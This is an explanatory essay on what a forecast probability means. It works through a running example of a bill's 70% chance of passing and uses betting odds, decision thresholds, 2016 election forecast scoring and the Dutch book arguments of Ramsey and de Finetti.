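# How to interpret a forecast probability: fair bets, long-run frequencies, and words such as "probably" and "most likely"

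## What a forecast probability states

A forecast probability is a number from 0 to 1, usually written as a percentage, that a forecaster attaches to something that may or may not happen. Weather services publish such numbers for rain, statisticians for elections and doctors for the course of a disease. People also forecast in words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives everyday examples of both kinds: "There's a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and "The Democrats will probably win the next election". Nearly everyone accepts the same rules for calculating with probabilities, as the statistician Philip Dawid notes in *On Individual Risk* (2018), but philosophers still disagree about what a probability describes, and so about what a listener may conclude from it.

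Suppose that on 1 September 2026 a forecaster says: "There is a 70% chance that the bill passes by 31 December."

### The event and the rules that settle it

The event is what the forecast is about, worded so that it either happens or does not. Here the event is that the bill passes by 31 December, so passage on 2 January would not count. The complement, that the bill does not pass by 31 December, has a probability of 30%. This follows from two standard rules, that the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to 1 and that the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up. A forecaster who gives 70% to the event and 40% to its complement has made a mistake, whatever the bill's prospects.

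If a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by the end of the year, the remaining 30% covers every way it could fail to pass by then. Parliament may vote it down, the government may shelve it, or a committee may hold it until the new year. These outcomes share the 30%, so that figure is not the chance of a defeat in parliament alone.

In a forecast about a bill, the word "passes" can refer to different events. Polymarket is a prediction market where people buy and sell tickets that pay out if an event happens. *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder* (Francis, 2026) gives its mid-September prices for the CLARITY Act, a US bill on digital assets, as 53% for a majority in the Senate and 19% for enactment in 2026. A newspaper could report either figure as the chance that the bill "passes".

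Forecasters deal with this by writing resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance that decide whether the event counts as having happened. The rules of one Polymarket question on the same bill, reproduced in Accrue's *Clarity Act signed into law in 2026?*, require that both chambers of Congress pass it and that the president sign it by 11:59 PM Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. They name the bill tracker on Congress.gov as the main source for checking. Solflare's *Which bills will become law in 2026?* gives the rules for a set of similar questions. Under those rules, a committee vote does not count as passage by a chamber, and passage by a chamber is distinct from becoming law.

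In the running example, the bill counts as passed if the parliament's official register shows that both chambers approved it and the head of state signed it by 23:59 on 31 December in the capital's time zone.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the forecasting website's advice to people who write its questions, includes a test for vague wording that it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who saw the future perfectly could say definitely whether the event happened. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" is hard to settle this way, because countries now rarely declare war and governments prefer phrases such as "special military operation". The question whether the United States will decline as a world power has the same problem. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the country will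 lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. People who worry about American decline worry about more than a ranking, but a probability for the vague question can't be checked against a definite outcome.

A forecast question can look clear and still be ambiguous. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders bet on who would perform there. The rapper Cardi B then appeared in the halftime show, where, according to the law firm Steptoe, she danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. Trading exceeded $47.3 million on the question at the exchange Kalshi and $10 million on a similar one at Polymarket. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that Polymarket ruled that she had performed, while Kalshi declined to decide and in effect gave refunds. Two forecasters who had each said 70%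 beforehand, one on each site, would therefore have been forecasting different events. Rethink Priorities, a research group, describes a smaller bet from 2016 that needed an arbiter near the end of 2021 because the parties had never settled what it means for a "restaurant" to "regularly sell" something.

### Odds

Gamblers, and some forecasters, express the same information as odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the bill, that is 0.7 divided by 0.3, or 7 to 3. To convert the odds back to a probability, the forecaster divides the first number by the sum of both: 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.7. "7 to 3" and "7 in 10" express the same probability, but their second numbers should not be confused, because the 3 counts only the failures and the 10 counts all the cases.

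Odds can also be given against an event. Odds of "4 to 1 against" mean four chances of failure for every one of success, so the probability is 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. British bookmakers quote odds this way. In *Probability notation for odds*, Fisher uses a football match for which William Hill offered 11/20 on a Liverpool win, so a winning $20 bet returned the stake plus $11. Those odds are 11 to 20 against, which gives a probability of 20 / (20 + 11), or 64.5%. The probabilities calculated this way for a Liverpool win, a Tottenham win and a draw add up to 105%. The extra five points are the bookmaker's margin, so a probability taken straight from a bookmaker's odds is usually a little too high.

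Near 0% and 100%, odds show differences between probabilities more clearly than percentages do. Raising a probability from 50% to 54% changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.17:1. Raising it from 95% to 99%, also four points, changes them from 19:1 to 99:1.

### One event, many dates

The 70% is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The forecaster may also have a fuller opinion about when the bill will pass, expressed as a distribution. A distribution is a list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, with probabilities that add up to 100%. Here is one that fits the forecast.

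| When the bill passes | Probability | Probability that it has passed by the end of this period |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| October 2026 | 35% | 45% |
| November 2026 | 10% | 55% |
| December 2026 | 15% | 70% |
| During 2027 | 12% | 82% |
| Later or never | 18% | 100% (all outcomes) |

The mode is the single most probable outcome, here October, which still has a 65% chance of being wrong. The median is the point with half the probability on each side. The cumulative probability is 45% by the end of October and 55% by the end of November, so the median falls in November. A forecaster with this distribution could name either month as the expected one, depending on whether the question is about the mode or the median.

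The table also gives different probabilities for two phrases that people often swap. The chance that the bill passes *in* 2027 is 12%, but the chance that it passes *by the end of* 2027 is 82%, because the second figure includes the chance that it passes before 2027. If the bill becomes law this October, it will have passed by the end of 2027 but not in 2027. The same distinction mattered to traders betting on a US budget bill in 2025. According to Polymarket data on the site Struct, the market on whether the bill would pass before July resolved No, and the market on whether it would pass between 1 and 6 July resolved Yes. Had it passed on 28 June, both results would have been reversed. A "by" probability can only stay level or rise as the deadline moves later, but an "in" probability can rise or fall from one period to the next. A low "in" probability may mean only that the forecaster expects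 the event sooner.

### Forecasts with an "if"

The forecaster might instead say: "If there is no early election, there is an 80% chance that the bill passes by 31 December." This is a conditional forecast, and it can sit comfortably beside the 70%. In the usual notation the probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

provided that B has some chance of happening. Say the forecaster gives 80% to there being no early election, and 64% to the combination of no early election and a passed bill. Then the conditional probability is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. Suppose further that if an election does come, which has a 20% chance, the bill has only a 30% chance of passing. The unconditional forecast weighs the two cases together: 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.70.

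A forecaster might give a bill an 80% chance of passing if there is no election, and a 70% chance overall. A listener who drops the "if" will mistake the 80% for the overall forecast. If an election does happen, the bill's fate doesn't count for or against the 80% forecast, because its condition wasn't met, but it still counts in judging the 70% forecast. The 80% is also not the chance that the bill would pass if someone prevented an election. A government in trouble may both lose its bills and fall early, and in that case preventing the election would not save the bill.

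The formula also shows why a forecast can fall when nothing seems to have happened. Suppose October ends and the bill has not passed. In the table, the chance of this was 55%, which included a 25% chance that the bill would pass in November or December. With no other news, the forecaster should now say 25 / 55, or about 45%, and the original 70% is out of date.

### Credence and chance

The 70% could measure the forecaster's state of mind, or something about the bill and the parliament that does not depend on who is looking. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, uses a coin to separate the two in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*. He asks people for the probability of heads before he flips it, and they say 50–50. He then flips the coin, peeks, covers it, and asks for *their* probability now. After some hesitation, most say 50–50 again. The coin has already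 landed, so nothing random remains and their second answer describes only what they do not know. Spiegelhalter, who has seen the coin, would say 0% or 100%.

The second answer is a credence, a person's degree of belief that an event will happen or has happened, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A chance, by contrast, is a probability that is supposed to exist in the world, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. It also distinguishes a third concept, how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, which depends neither on anyone's actual confidence nor on physics.

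For Dawid, a credence, or personal probability, depends on the event, the person who assigns it and the information that person has, so two weather forecasters may give different probabilities for the same rain without either having made a mistake. Likewise, a party whip who has counted the votes and a journalist who has not may reasonably give the bill different probabilities, such as 90% and 70%. One of Dawid's examples is Barack Obama's remark, a few days after announcing the death of Osama bin Laden, that the raid had been "a 55/45 situation" because nobody could say definitely that bin Laden was there. Read as a personal probability, the 55% was a credence about a settled fact, like the covered coin, since bin Laden either was in the compound or was not.

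Whether the bill itself also has a chance is a harder question, and Spiegelhalter thinks it does not. He allows something close to an objective probability for dice, roulette wheels, shuffled cards and genetic inheritance, and leaves quantum physics aside. For weather, sport and economics, he denies that there is any true probability for the forecaster to estimate. A temperature forecast can be checked against a thermometer the next day, but there is no "probability-ometer". His title draws on the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti's slogan that probability does not exist, which is easy to misread. Costa (2026) objects in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”* that de Finetti was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world.

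Other philosophers believe that single events have chances. Karl Popper held that a particular coin toss, under given conditions, has a propensity to land heads, much as a lump of arsenic has a propensity to kill. David Lewis connected chance to credence with the rule that anyone who learns only that an event's chance is 0.6 should adopt a credence of 0.6. Dawid objects that this rule doesn't help anyone find out what the chance is.

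The dispute affects what it would mean for the forecaster to be wrong. If the bill has an objective chance of passing, the 70% is an estimate of that chance and could be inaccurate. The true figure might be 60%, in which case the forecaster would be ten points off even if the bill passed. If there are only credences, there is no true figure to compare with the 70%, so a critic has to point to evidence the forecaster ignored, probabilities that are inconsistent with each other, or how the forecaster's judgements compare with events over time. In practice, neither side can look up the chance, and both will see only one outcome for the bill.

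A forecaster who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing could mean one of three things. The first is that the bill will pass, in which case the forecaster is wrong if it doesn't. The second is that 7 to 3 are fair odds, so the forecaster should be equally willing to bet for or against the bill at those odds, and 70 cents is the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if it passes. The third is that about 70% of all the events to which the forecaster gives 70% should happen, a match that statisticians call calibration.

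## The difference between a probability and a prediction

A forecast that a bill is 70% likely to pass also gives it a 30% chance of failing, so reading it as a statement that the bill will pass is a mistake. A flat statement that an event will or will not happen, with no probability attached, is a categorical prediction. Turning the 70% into a categorical prediction, or into an act such as hiring staff to comply with the new law, takes a decision rule, which sets how high the probability must be before someone makes the prediction or acts. The right rule depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, which the 70% doesn't measure.

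### When to take an umbrella

A walker who decides in the morning whether to carry an umbrella can go wrong in two ways. Carrying it on a dry day is a false alarm, and leaving it at home on a wet day is a miss. Let a false alarm cost F and a miss cost M, and let the correct choices cost nothing. If the probability of rain is p, carrying the umbrella costs (1 − p) × F on average and leaving it at home costs p × M. Carrying is cheaper when

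(1 − p) × F < p × M.

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the walker should carry the umbrella when

p > F / (F + M).

If carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet causes 3, taking the umbrella is better when the chance of rain is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. At a 30% chance of rain, taking it causes 0.7 units of annoyance on average and leaving it at home causes 0.9. The walker should take the umbrella even though the day will probably stay dry.

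The costs in the formula measure how much worse a choice turned out than the alternative, so carrying an umbrella in the rain costs nothing, even though it weighs the same in any weather. If carrying always costs 1 and a soaking costs 4, a walker caught in the rain without an umbrella is 3 worse off than with one, a walker who carries one on a dry day is 1 worse off than without it, and the threshold is again 25%.

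If rain falls on 30 of 100 such mornings, always carrying an umbrella costs 70 and never carrying one costs 90. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves a general version of this. If the forecast probabilities add up to the number of events that occur, within each group of events that matter equally to a person, then the expected total equals the total the person gets, and the choice with the better expected total is in fact better. Höltgen admits that exact agreement is a strong assumption, and shows that approximate agreement gives approximately the right total.

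Someone carrying a laptop in a cloth bag might consider getting wet 9 times as bad as carrying an umbrella needlessly, so their threshold for taking one is a 10% chance of rain. Someone who only has to cross a car park might consider the two equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. If both accept a 30% forecast, the laptop owner takes an umbrella and the other person does not. People can also act alike on very different numbers. A commenter on *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that 55% and 98% are both past the threshold for "umbrella weather", so the difference hardly matters to that choice.

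The same formula applies to larger stakes. At a 2015 seminar led by Philip Tetlock, who runs forecasting tournaments, the advertising executive Rory Sutherland remarked that a 5% chance of Iraq having weapons of mass destruction might have been enough to justify invading. By the formula, a 5% threshold is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether it was that much worse is a question about war and weapons that no probability can settle. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, called the invasion a "multitrillion dollar mistake". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman added that Vice President Dick Cheney had gone further and accepted any probability above zero. That would follow only if a false alarm did no harm, or if a miss were infinitely bad.

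### The wrong side of maybe

The threshold is 50% only when a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. Yet people commonly treat any number above 50% as a prediction that the event will happen, and any number below it as a prediction that it won't. Tetlock calls this the "wrong side of maybe" fallacy. When a forecaster says 70% and the event doesn't happen, people conclude that the forecaster was wrong because 70 is more than 50. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, complained of the same habit in the Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling*, saying that in politics, "if anything less than 50 percent happens, you're wrong".

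Anyone who grades forecasts this way gives 51% and 99% the same mark, and gives 49% and 51% opposite marks.

Forecasters sometimes encourage readers to treat a probability as a prediction. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Daily Kos (2016), a liberal news site, gave Hillary Clinton a 92% chance of beating Donald Trump and wrote that she "will be the next president" unless the polls were as wrong as in 1948, when they missed Harry Truman's victory. Nate Silver was more careful. In late October, with Clinton at 83–85%, he wrote that she would "probably" win, and on election day, with her at about 72%, that she would "most likely" win. The statisticians Harry Crane and Ryan Martin (2017) still object to this wording in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*. They argue that the probabilities are not themselves a prediction, because "a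 prediction is an interpretation of the probabilities". If Silver had been forced to choose, he had good reason to pick Clinton, but he wasn't, and he could have said the race was too close to call.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Trump won on 8 November 2016. The Independent reported that FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning and Trump 28.6%. After the vote, FiveThirtyEight reported that other models had given Trump chances of 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%, and that betting markets had given him 18%. The Upshot (2016), the data section of The New York Times, gave the 15% forecast and compared it to the chance that a professional American football kicker misses a 37-yard field goal. The news site HuffPost gave the 2% forecast after simulating the election 10 million times and counting 9.8 million Clinton wins.

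The figure below 1% came from the Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang. But on election morning, *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016) gave Clinton a 93% chance of winning under a revised assumption about polling error, while the site's readers were still discussing 98–99%. A day later, *Looking ahead* (Wang, 2016) referred to the site's probability as 99%.

The forecasters agreed on much more than you would guess from these numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) noted that on election day Silver's and Wang's models both had Clinton about 3 points ahead nationally, and expected her to win 302 and 307 electoral votes respectively, with 270 needed. Both models therefore made the same categorical prediction, a Clinton win, but they differed over how far the polls might be off in the same direction everywhere. Silver's FiveThirtyEight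 assumed that if polls missed in one state they would probably miss in similar states too, so it gave an upset a higher probability.

Two standard scores measure how far a probability was from the outcome. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both. For FiveThirtyEight and the event "Trump wins", they are

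Brier: (0.286 − 1)² = 0.510

logarithmic: −ln(0.286) = 1.25.

The table gives the same calculation for the other forecasts and for someone who always says 50%. It uses exactly 1% for the Princeton figure, which is a little generous.

| Forecaster | Chance given to Trump | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Brier score if Clinton had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.250 |
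| FiveThirtyEight | 28.6% | 0.510 | 1.25 | 0.082 |
| The Upshot | 15% | 0.723 | 1.90 | 0.023 |
| Daily Kos | 8% | 0.846 | 2.53 | 0.006 |
| HuffPost | 2% | 0.960 | 3.91 | 0.0004 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0001 |

The logarithmic score penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily than the Brier score. If the Princeton figure had been 0.1%, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.980 to 0.998, but the logarithmic score would have risen from 4.61 to 6.91. At 0%, the logarithmic score would have been infinite, which Tetlock describes as "reputational death". A forecaster can recover, slowly, from the worst possible Brier score.

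Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score from stating their actual credence. If a forecaster has credence q and states probability p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = q. A forecaster who thinks Clinton has a 71.4% chance expects a score of 0.204 from saying so, and 0.286 from rounding up to "Clinton will win" (p = 1).

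### How much one result can show

The ratio of the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened measures how strongly the result favours one over the other. For FiveThirtyEight and a 1% forecast, the ratio is 0.286 / 0.01, or about 29. Someone who had thought the two models equally credible, and considered no others, should afterwards have given odds of about 29 to 1 in favour of FiveThirtyEight's. The logarithmic scores contain the same information, since the difference between 4.61 and 1.25 is, apart from rounding, the natural logarithm of that ratio. If we judge Wang's 93% forecast for Clinton instead, the ratio falls to about 4.

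If Clinton had won, the result would have favoured the 1% forecast by a factor of only about 1.4 (0.99 / 0.714). An overconfident forecaster gains a little each time the favourite wins and loses heavily when it doesn't, so they can look best after a few elections in which the favourites win.

However, the result does not show that FiveThirtyEight was right. Always saying 50% requires no knowledge of politics, yet it did better than every forecaster in the table and gave a Trump win about 1.75 times the probability that FiveThirtyEight did (0.5 / 0.286). Anyone who had been certain of a Trump win would have had a perfect score of zero. If Trump's chance really was 28.6%, always saying 50% would beat the perfect forecast whenever he won, which would be in 28.6% of such elections.

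A forecaster who picks election winners better than a coin toss may need decades to show it. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin with a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead, a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of being level. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

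This comparison counts only who picked the winner. Grimmer and colleagues also scored the probabilities themselves, in a simplified world where the favourite always has an 89% chance. A forecaster who always said 89% would need seven elections, or 28 years, to be reliably ahead of one who always said 50%, and 2,588 years to be reliably ahead of one who always said 85%. Real elections would take even longer, because the calculation assumes that elections are independent and don't change over time.

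State results seem to offer a way out, since each presidential election includes 51 of them, counting the District of Columbia. *Election forecast performance* (2016) puts FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score over the states at 0.066, far below the 0.510 for the national result. But many states are easy to call, and polling errors run together across states. Grimmer and colleagues express the problem as a formula for how uncertain an estimate of a forecaster's accuracy remains after T elections with N state contests in each:

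variance = σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T.

Here σ² is the variance of the forecaster's success in a single contest, and ρ is the correlation between contests in the same year. Adding states shrinks only the first term. If ρ is 0.2, the 51 contests provide about as much information as four or five independent ones.

### Whether such a forecast can ever be wrong

The day after Trump's win, the statistician Rafael Irizarry wrote that Silver had "once again" got it right. Crane and Martin found this hard to accept. People had praised Silver for getting 2008 and 2012 right, when the favourite won, and now a statistician was praising him when the favourite lost. Crane and Martin asked whether the analysis could ever be incorrect.

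One way to judge a probability is to look at many forecasts. *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (Irizarry, 2016) argues that someone who gives the favourite a 70% chance in each of ten elections should miss about three times, and that a forecaster who never missed would have been wrong to say 70%. That goes slightly too far, because even with perfect forecasts all ten favourites would win about 2.8% of the time. Ten straight wins would be strong evidence, but not proof, that 70% was too low, and it would take 40 years of presidential elections to collect that evidence.

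Silver's own remarks suggest that some forecasts are more wrong than others. He told the Harvard Gazette that forecasters who gave Trump a 1% chance deserved damage to their reputations. He also didn't defend FiveThirtyEight's earlier forecasts of the Republican nomination, which had put Trump's chances at 2% in August 2015 and 12–13% the following January. According to Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016), Silver noted that it is hard to judge forecasts by a single nomination, but thought that most of the problem may have been that those numbers didn't come from a statistical model.

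A critic can also find a mistake in a forecast's reasoning, whatever the outcome. Wang admitted that he had underestimated by a factor of five how far the polls might all be off in the same direction. Silver had called such high probabilities for Clinton "not defensible" before the result was known, and that criticism would have been just as valid if she had won.

Stating a number at least allows this kind of argument. In *Guessing Games*, an episode of the radio programme Hidden Brain, Tetlock observed that someone who had said there was a "distinct possibility" of a Clinton win would have been safe whatever happened.

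The objection is still correct about a single result and a middling probability. No result on 8 November could have refuted the 28.6% forecast, so Trump's victory could not confirm it either. FiveThirtyEight claimed that the outcome "validates important features of our approach". Its best evidence was that Trump won the presidency while losing the popular vote, an outcome to which the model had given a probability of over 10%, though this was still only one election.

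### Crane and Martin's complaint

Crane and Martin argue that the 2016 forecasts were ineffective because readers could not tell how much the polls revealed about the winner or how far to trust the model. They set aside whether the probabilities were right.

A figure such as 72% is hard to interpret partly because it is the share of simulated elections that Clinton won. Crane and Martin call this a synthetic frequency, since it describes the model and nobody can run the real election many times. The figure also changes with the model. In October, Silver wrote that Clinton's 85% chance at the time would have been anywhere from 90% to 99.8% under other assumptions, yet FiveThirtyEight's headline forecast was a single figure.

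Crane and Martin propose that forecasters interpret only small probabilities. A forecaster would choose a cutoff, such as 5%, and publish the set of candidates whose chances exceed it. At 5%, FiveThirtyEight and The New York Times would have published "Clinton or Trump", and HuffPost and Princeton would have published "Clinton". (Crane and Martin use 91% for the Times, whose final figure was 85%, but both figures give the same set.) They prove that, if the model is correct and the cutoff is small enough, the chance that the set leaves out the winner is no higher than the cutoff. HuffPost and Princeton would still have left out the winner, as Crane and Martin point out, because the guarantee depends on the model being correct.

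One proposal for dealing with doubts about the model is for forecasters to calculate each candidate's chances under every reasonable model and report the highest. For example, suppose a poll of 1,000 people finds 475 for Clinton, 425 for Trump and 100 who don't answer. If the forecaster ignores those 100, Trump has a 43% chance of winning. If all of them secretly support Clinton, his chance is 32%, and if they all support him, it is 56%. Under this proposal, the forecaster shouldn't name a winner. Deciding which models are reasonable also takes judgement.

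The complaint fits the 98% and 99% forecasts best. The forecaster behind HuffPost's 98% later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such probabilities to the public is "at best a disservice". The complaint fits FiveThirtyEight less well, because its final headline before the vote described "a wide range of outcomes". Whether voters understood the numbers is a separate question that takes experiments to answer.

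The proposed remedy also discards something useful. Crane and Martin hold that only very small probabilities, and so very large ones, are fit to act on. But the walker with the umbrella acts sensibly on 30%. Suppose that in November 2016 an exporter could prepare for a Trump presidency at a cost of 1, whoever won, and that being caught unprepared would cost 4. If p is the probability of a Trump win, preparing is cheaper on average when 1 is less than 4 × p, which means when p is above 25%. The exporter should therefore prepare on FiveThirtyEight's 28.6% but not on The Upshot's 15%. A forecast of "Clinton or Trump" from both would not have helped the exporter decide.

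## Probability as a fair bet

A forecast probability can be read as the fair price of a bet. A forecaster who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing treats 70 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes and nothing if it doesn't. The forecaster would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. Similarly, the philosopher Alan Hájek writes that a credence of ½ in heads corresponds to valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. The stake need not be money, since someone who carries an umbrella because of a 30% chance of rain is also betting, with annoyance as the stake. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, working independently in Italy, built theories of probability on this link between belief and betting. Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" dates from 1926, and de Finetti's best-known early paper from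 1937.

In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a buyer pays qS for a ticket that pays S if an event happens. The buyer gains S − qS if it happens and loses qS if it doesn't. With q = 0.70 and S = $100, the buyer gains $30 or loses $70, so someone who believes the event is 70% likely expects a net gain of 0.7 × $30 − 0.3 × $70 = $0. At a price of $60, the same person expects to gain $10 by buying, and at $80, expects to gain $10 by selling.

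De Finetti often wrote as if bets defined probability, and philosophers have criticized him for it. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti meant bets only to measure credences, which people hold before anyone offers them a bet. A person who refused every bet would have no credences if bets defined them, but if bets only measure credences, a refusal or an odd price is a fault in the measurement.

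### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Ramsey and de Finetti observed that people whose credences break the rules of probability are open to one. Take a forecaster who gives 70% to the bill passing and 40% to its not passing. The argument against this forecaster has four steps:

1. A person with credence q in an event should be willing to buy or sell a $1 ticket on it for q dollars. So the forecaster will pay $0.70 for a ticket on the bill passing and $0.40 for a ticket on its not passing.
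2. A person who is willing to make each of several bets should be willing to make them all. So the forecaster will buy both tickets, for $1.10.
3. The bill will either pass or not, so exactly one ticket pays. The forecaster gets back $1.00 and has lost 10 cents.
4. Credences that commit a person to a certain loss are irrational. So the forecaster should change at least one of the two numbers.

A bookmaker can do the same to anyone whose numbers break the rules, sometimes by buying tickets instead of selling them.

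| Forecaster's credences | Bookmaker's trades | Forecaster's certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 70%, doesn't pass 40% | Sells both tickets for $1.10 | 10 cents |
| Passes 70%, doesn't pass 20% | Buys both tickets for $0.90 | 10 cents |
| October 35%, November 10%, "October or November" 50% | Sells the combined ticket for $0.50, buys the two separate ones for $0.45 | 5 cents |

In the last row, if the bill passes in either month, the forecaster collects $1 on the combined ticket and pays $1 on one of the others, and so still loses 5 cents.

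Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955 that if a person's credences obey the rules, no finite set of bets at the matching prices guarantees that person a loss. The argument would have little force if obeying the rules did not prevent such a loss.

David Lewis extended the argument to changes of mind, aiming to show that people should plan to revise their credences by the formula for conditional probability, as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains. In the forecast for the bill, the chance that it would not pass by the end of October was 55%, and the chance that it would pass in November or December was 25%. If October ends without passage, the 70% should therefore fall to 25/55, or about 45%. Suppose the forecaster plans to go on saying 70% instead, and a bookmaker knows this. Today the bookmaker buys from the forecaster, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if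 the bill passes in November or December. The bookmaker also sells the forecaster a ticket that pays 70 cents if the bill has not passed by the end of October, for 0.55 × 70 = 38.5 cents. The forecaster thinks both prices are fair and is now down 13.5 cents.

If the bill passes by the end of October, both tickets are worthless and the forecaster loses 13.5 cents. If it doesn't, the forecaster collects 70 cents and, following the plan, spends it on a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes by 31 December. Any payout from that ticket exactly covers what the forecaster owes on the ticket sold earlier, so the loss is again 13.5 cents.

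### What the argument proves

Critics have attacked every step except the arithmetic. One step assumes that someone who would accept each bet singly would also accept them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because he might then have to walk home. Bets can also interfere with each other. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* imagines someone who has already bet heavily that she will buy no more bets today. She may refuse another bet however likely she thinks she is to win it. The usual reply is to measure payoffs by their value to the bettor instead of in dollars, but the argument still has to assume that these values add up.

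The claim that a possible loss makes a credence irrational is weaker still. The forecaster can decline to bet, or may never meet a cunning bookmaker. A foolish bookmaker might buy both tickets for $1.10, giving the forecaster a certain profit of 10 cents. Hájek turned this into a mirror-image "Czech Book Argument" for breaking the rules, and then showed how to block it. If people accept any bet that is fair or better than fair by their own credences, a person with credences of 70% and 30% would also sell both tickets for $1.10. Obeying the rules therefore prevents the certain loss without giving up the certain profit.

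Ramsey seems to have had a different fault in mind. The two tickets together always pay $1, but the forecaster values them at $1.10. Ramsey wrote that such a person's choices would depend on the form in which the options were offered. That is a mistake even if no bookmaker exists, so the objections about refusing to bet and about a foolish bookmaker don't apply to it.

The argument still has the awkward consequence that people must be completely certain of every logical truth. Someone who has not heard of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can reasonably be less than sure of it. Someone who knows only that a mathematical statement is either provable or refutable might give it 50%, even while knowing that the ticket's fair price is either $0 or $1. The encyclopedia therefore concludes only that, if credences guide a person's choices in the way the argument assumes, breaking the rules is a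 defect in how that person values options. For a forecast about a bill, where logic alone doesn't settle the outcome, that is enough reason to reject the combination of 70% and 40%.

### What a cautious person will pay

The price of a ticket matches the credence only for people who value money in proportion to its amount, and few do when the sums are large. Suppose the forecaster has $1,000 in all and values wealth by its logarithm, so that going from $1,000 to $2,000 is as welcome as going from $2,000 to $4,000. A ticket that pays $500 if the bill passes is worth $350 on average to someone with a credence of 70%. The most this forecaster will pay for it is the x that solves

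0.7 × ln(1,500 − x) + 0.3 × ln(1,000 − x) = ln(1,000),

which is about $320. An observer who divides 320 by 500 will conclude that the forecaster's credence is 64%. If the observer asks the forecaster to sell the same ticket instead, the lowest acceptable price is about $373, which looks like 75%.

The standard reply is to keep the stakes small. For a ticket that pays $5, the most the same forecaster would pay is within a tenth of a percentage point of 70% of the payout. De Finetti wanted limits on stakes for this reason, but Ramsey had already noted that stakes can also be too small, because of a "reluctance to bother with trifles". A person who can win or lose only pennies may not think hard enough to name an accurate price.

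### Two prices instead of one

Many people with a view about the bill would neither buy a ticket at 70 cents nor sell one at that price. One way to describe them is to drop the assumption of a single price, which Hájek himself makes only to relax later. Suppose the forecaster would buy at 60 cents or less, sell at 75 cents or more, and do nothing in between. Theorists call these two prices the lower and upper probabilities of the event, and they call credences of this kind imprecise probabilities.

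Imprecise credences needn't lead to a Dutch book. The forecaster will pay at most 60 cents for a ticket on the bill and will sell one for no less than 75 cents. Selling at 75 cents gives the same result as buying a ticket against the bill for 25 cents, since either trade gains 75 cents if the bill fails and loses 25 cents if it passes. The forecaster will therefore pay at most 25 cents for a ticket against the bill. The two top buying prices add up to 85 cents, so nobody can sell this forecaster both tickets for more than a dollar.

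A gap between the two prices doesn't prove that the credence is imprecise, though. The cautious forecaster above has a credence of exactly 70% and still buys at 64 and sells at 75. A delay before the event can also widen the gap, as the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom has pointed out, because the seller of a ticket can use the buyer's money until then.

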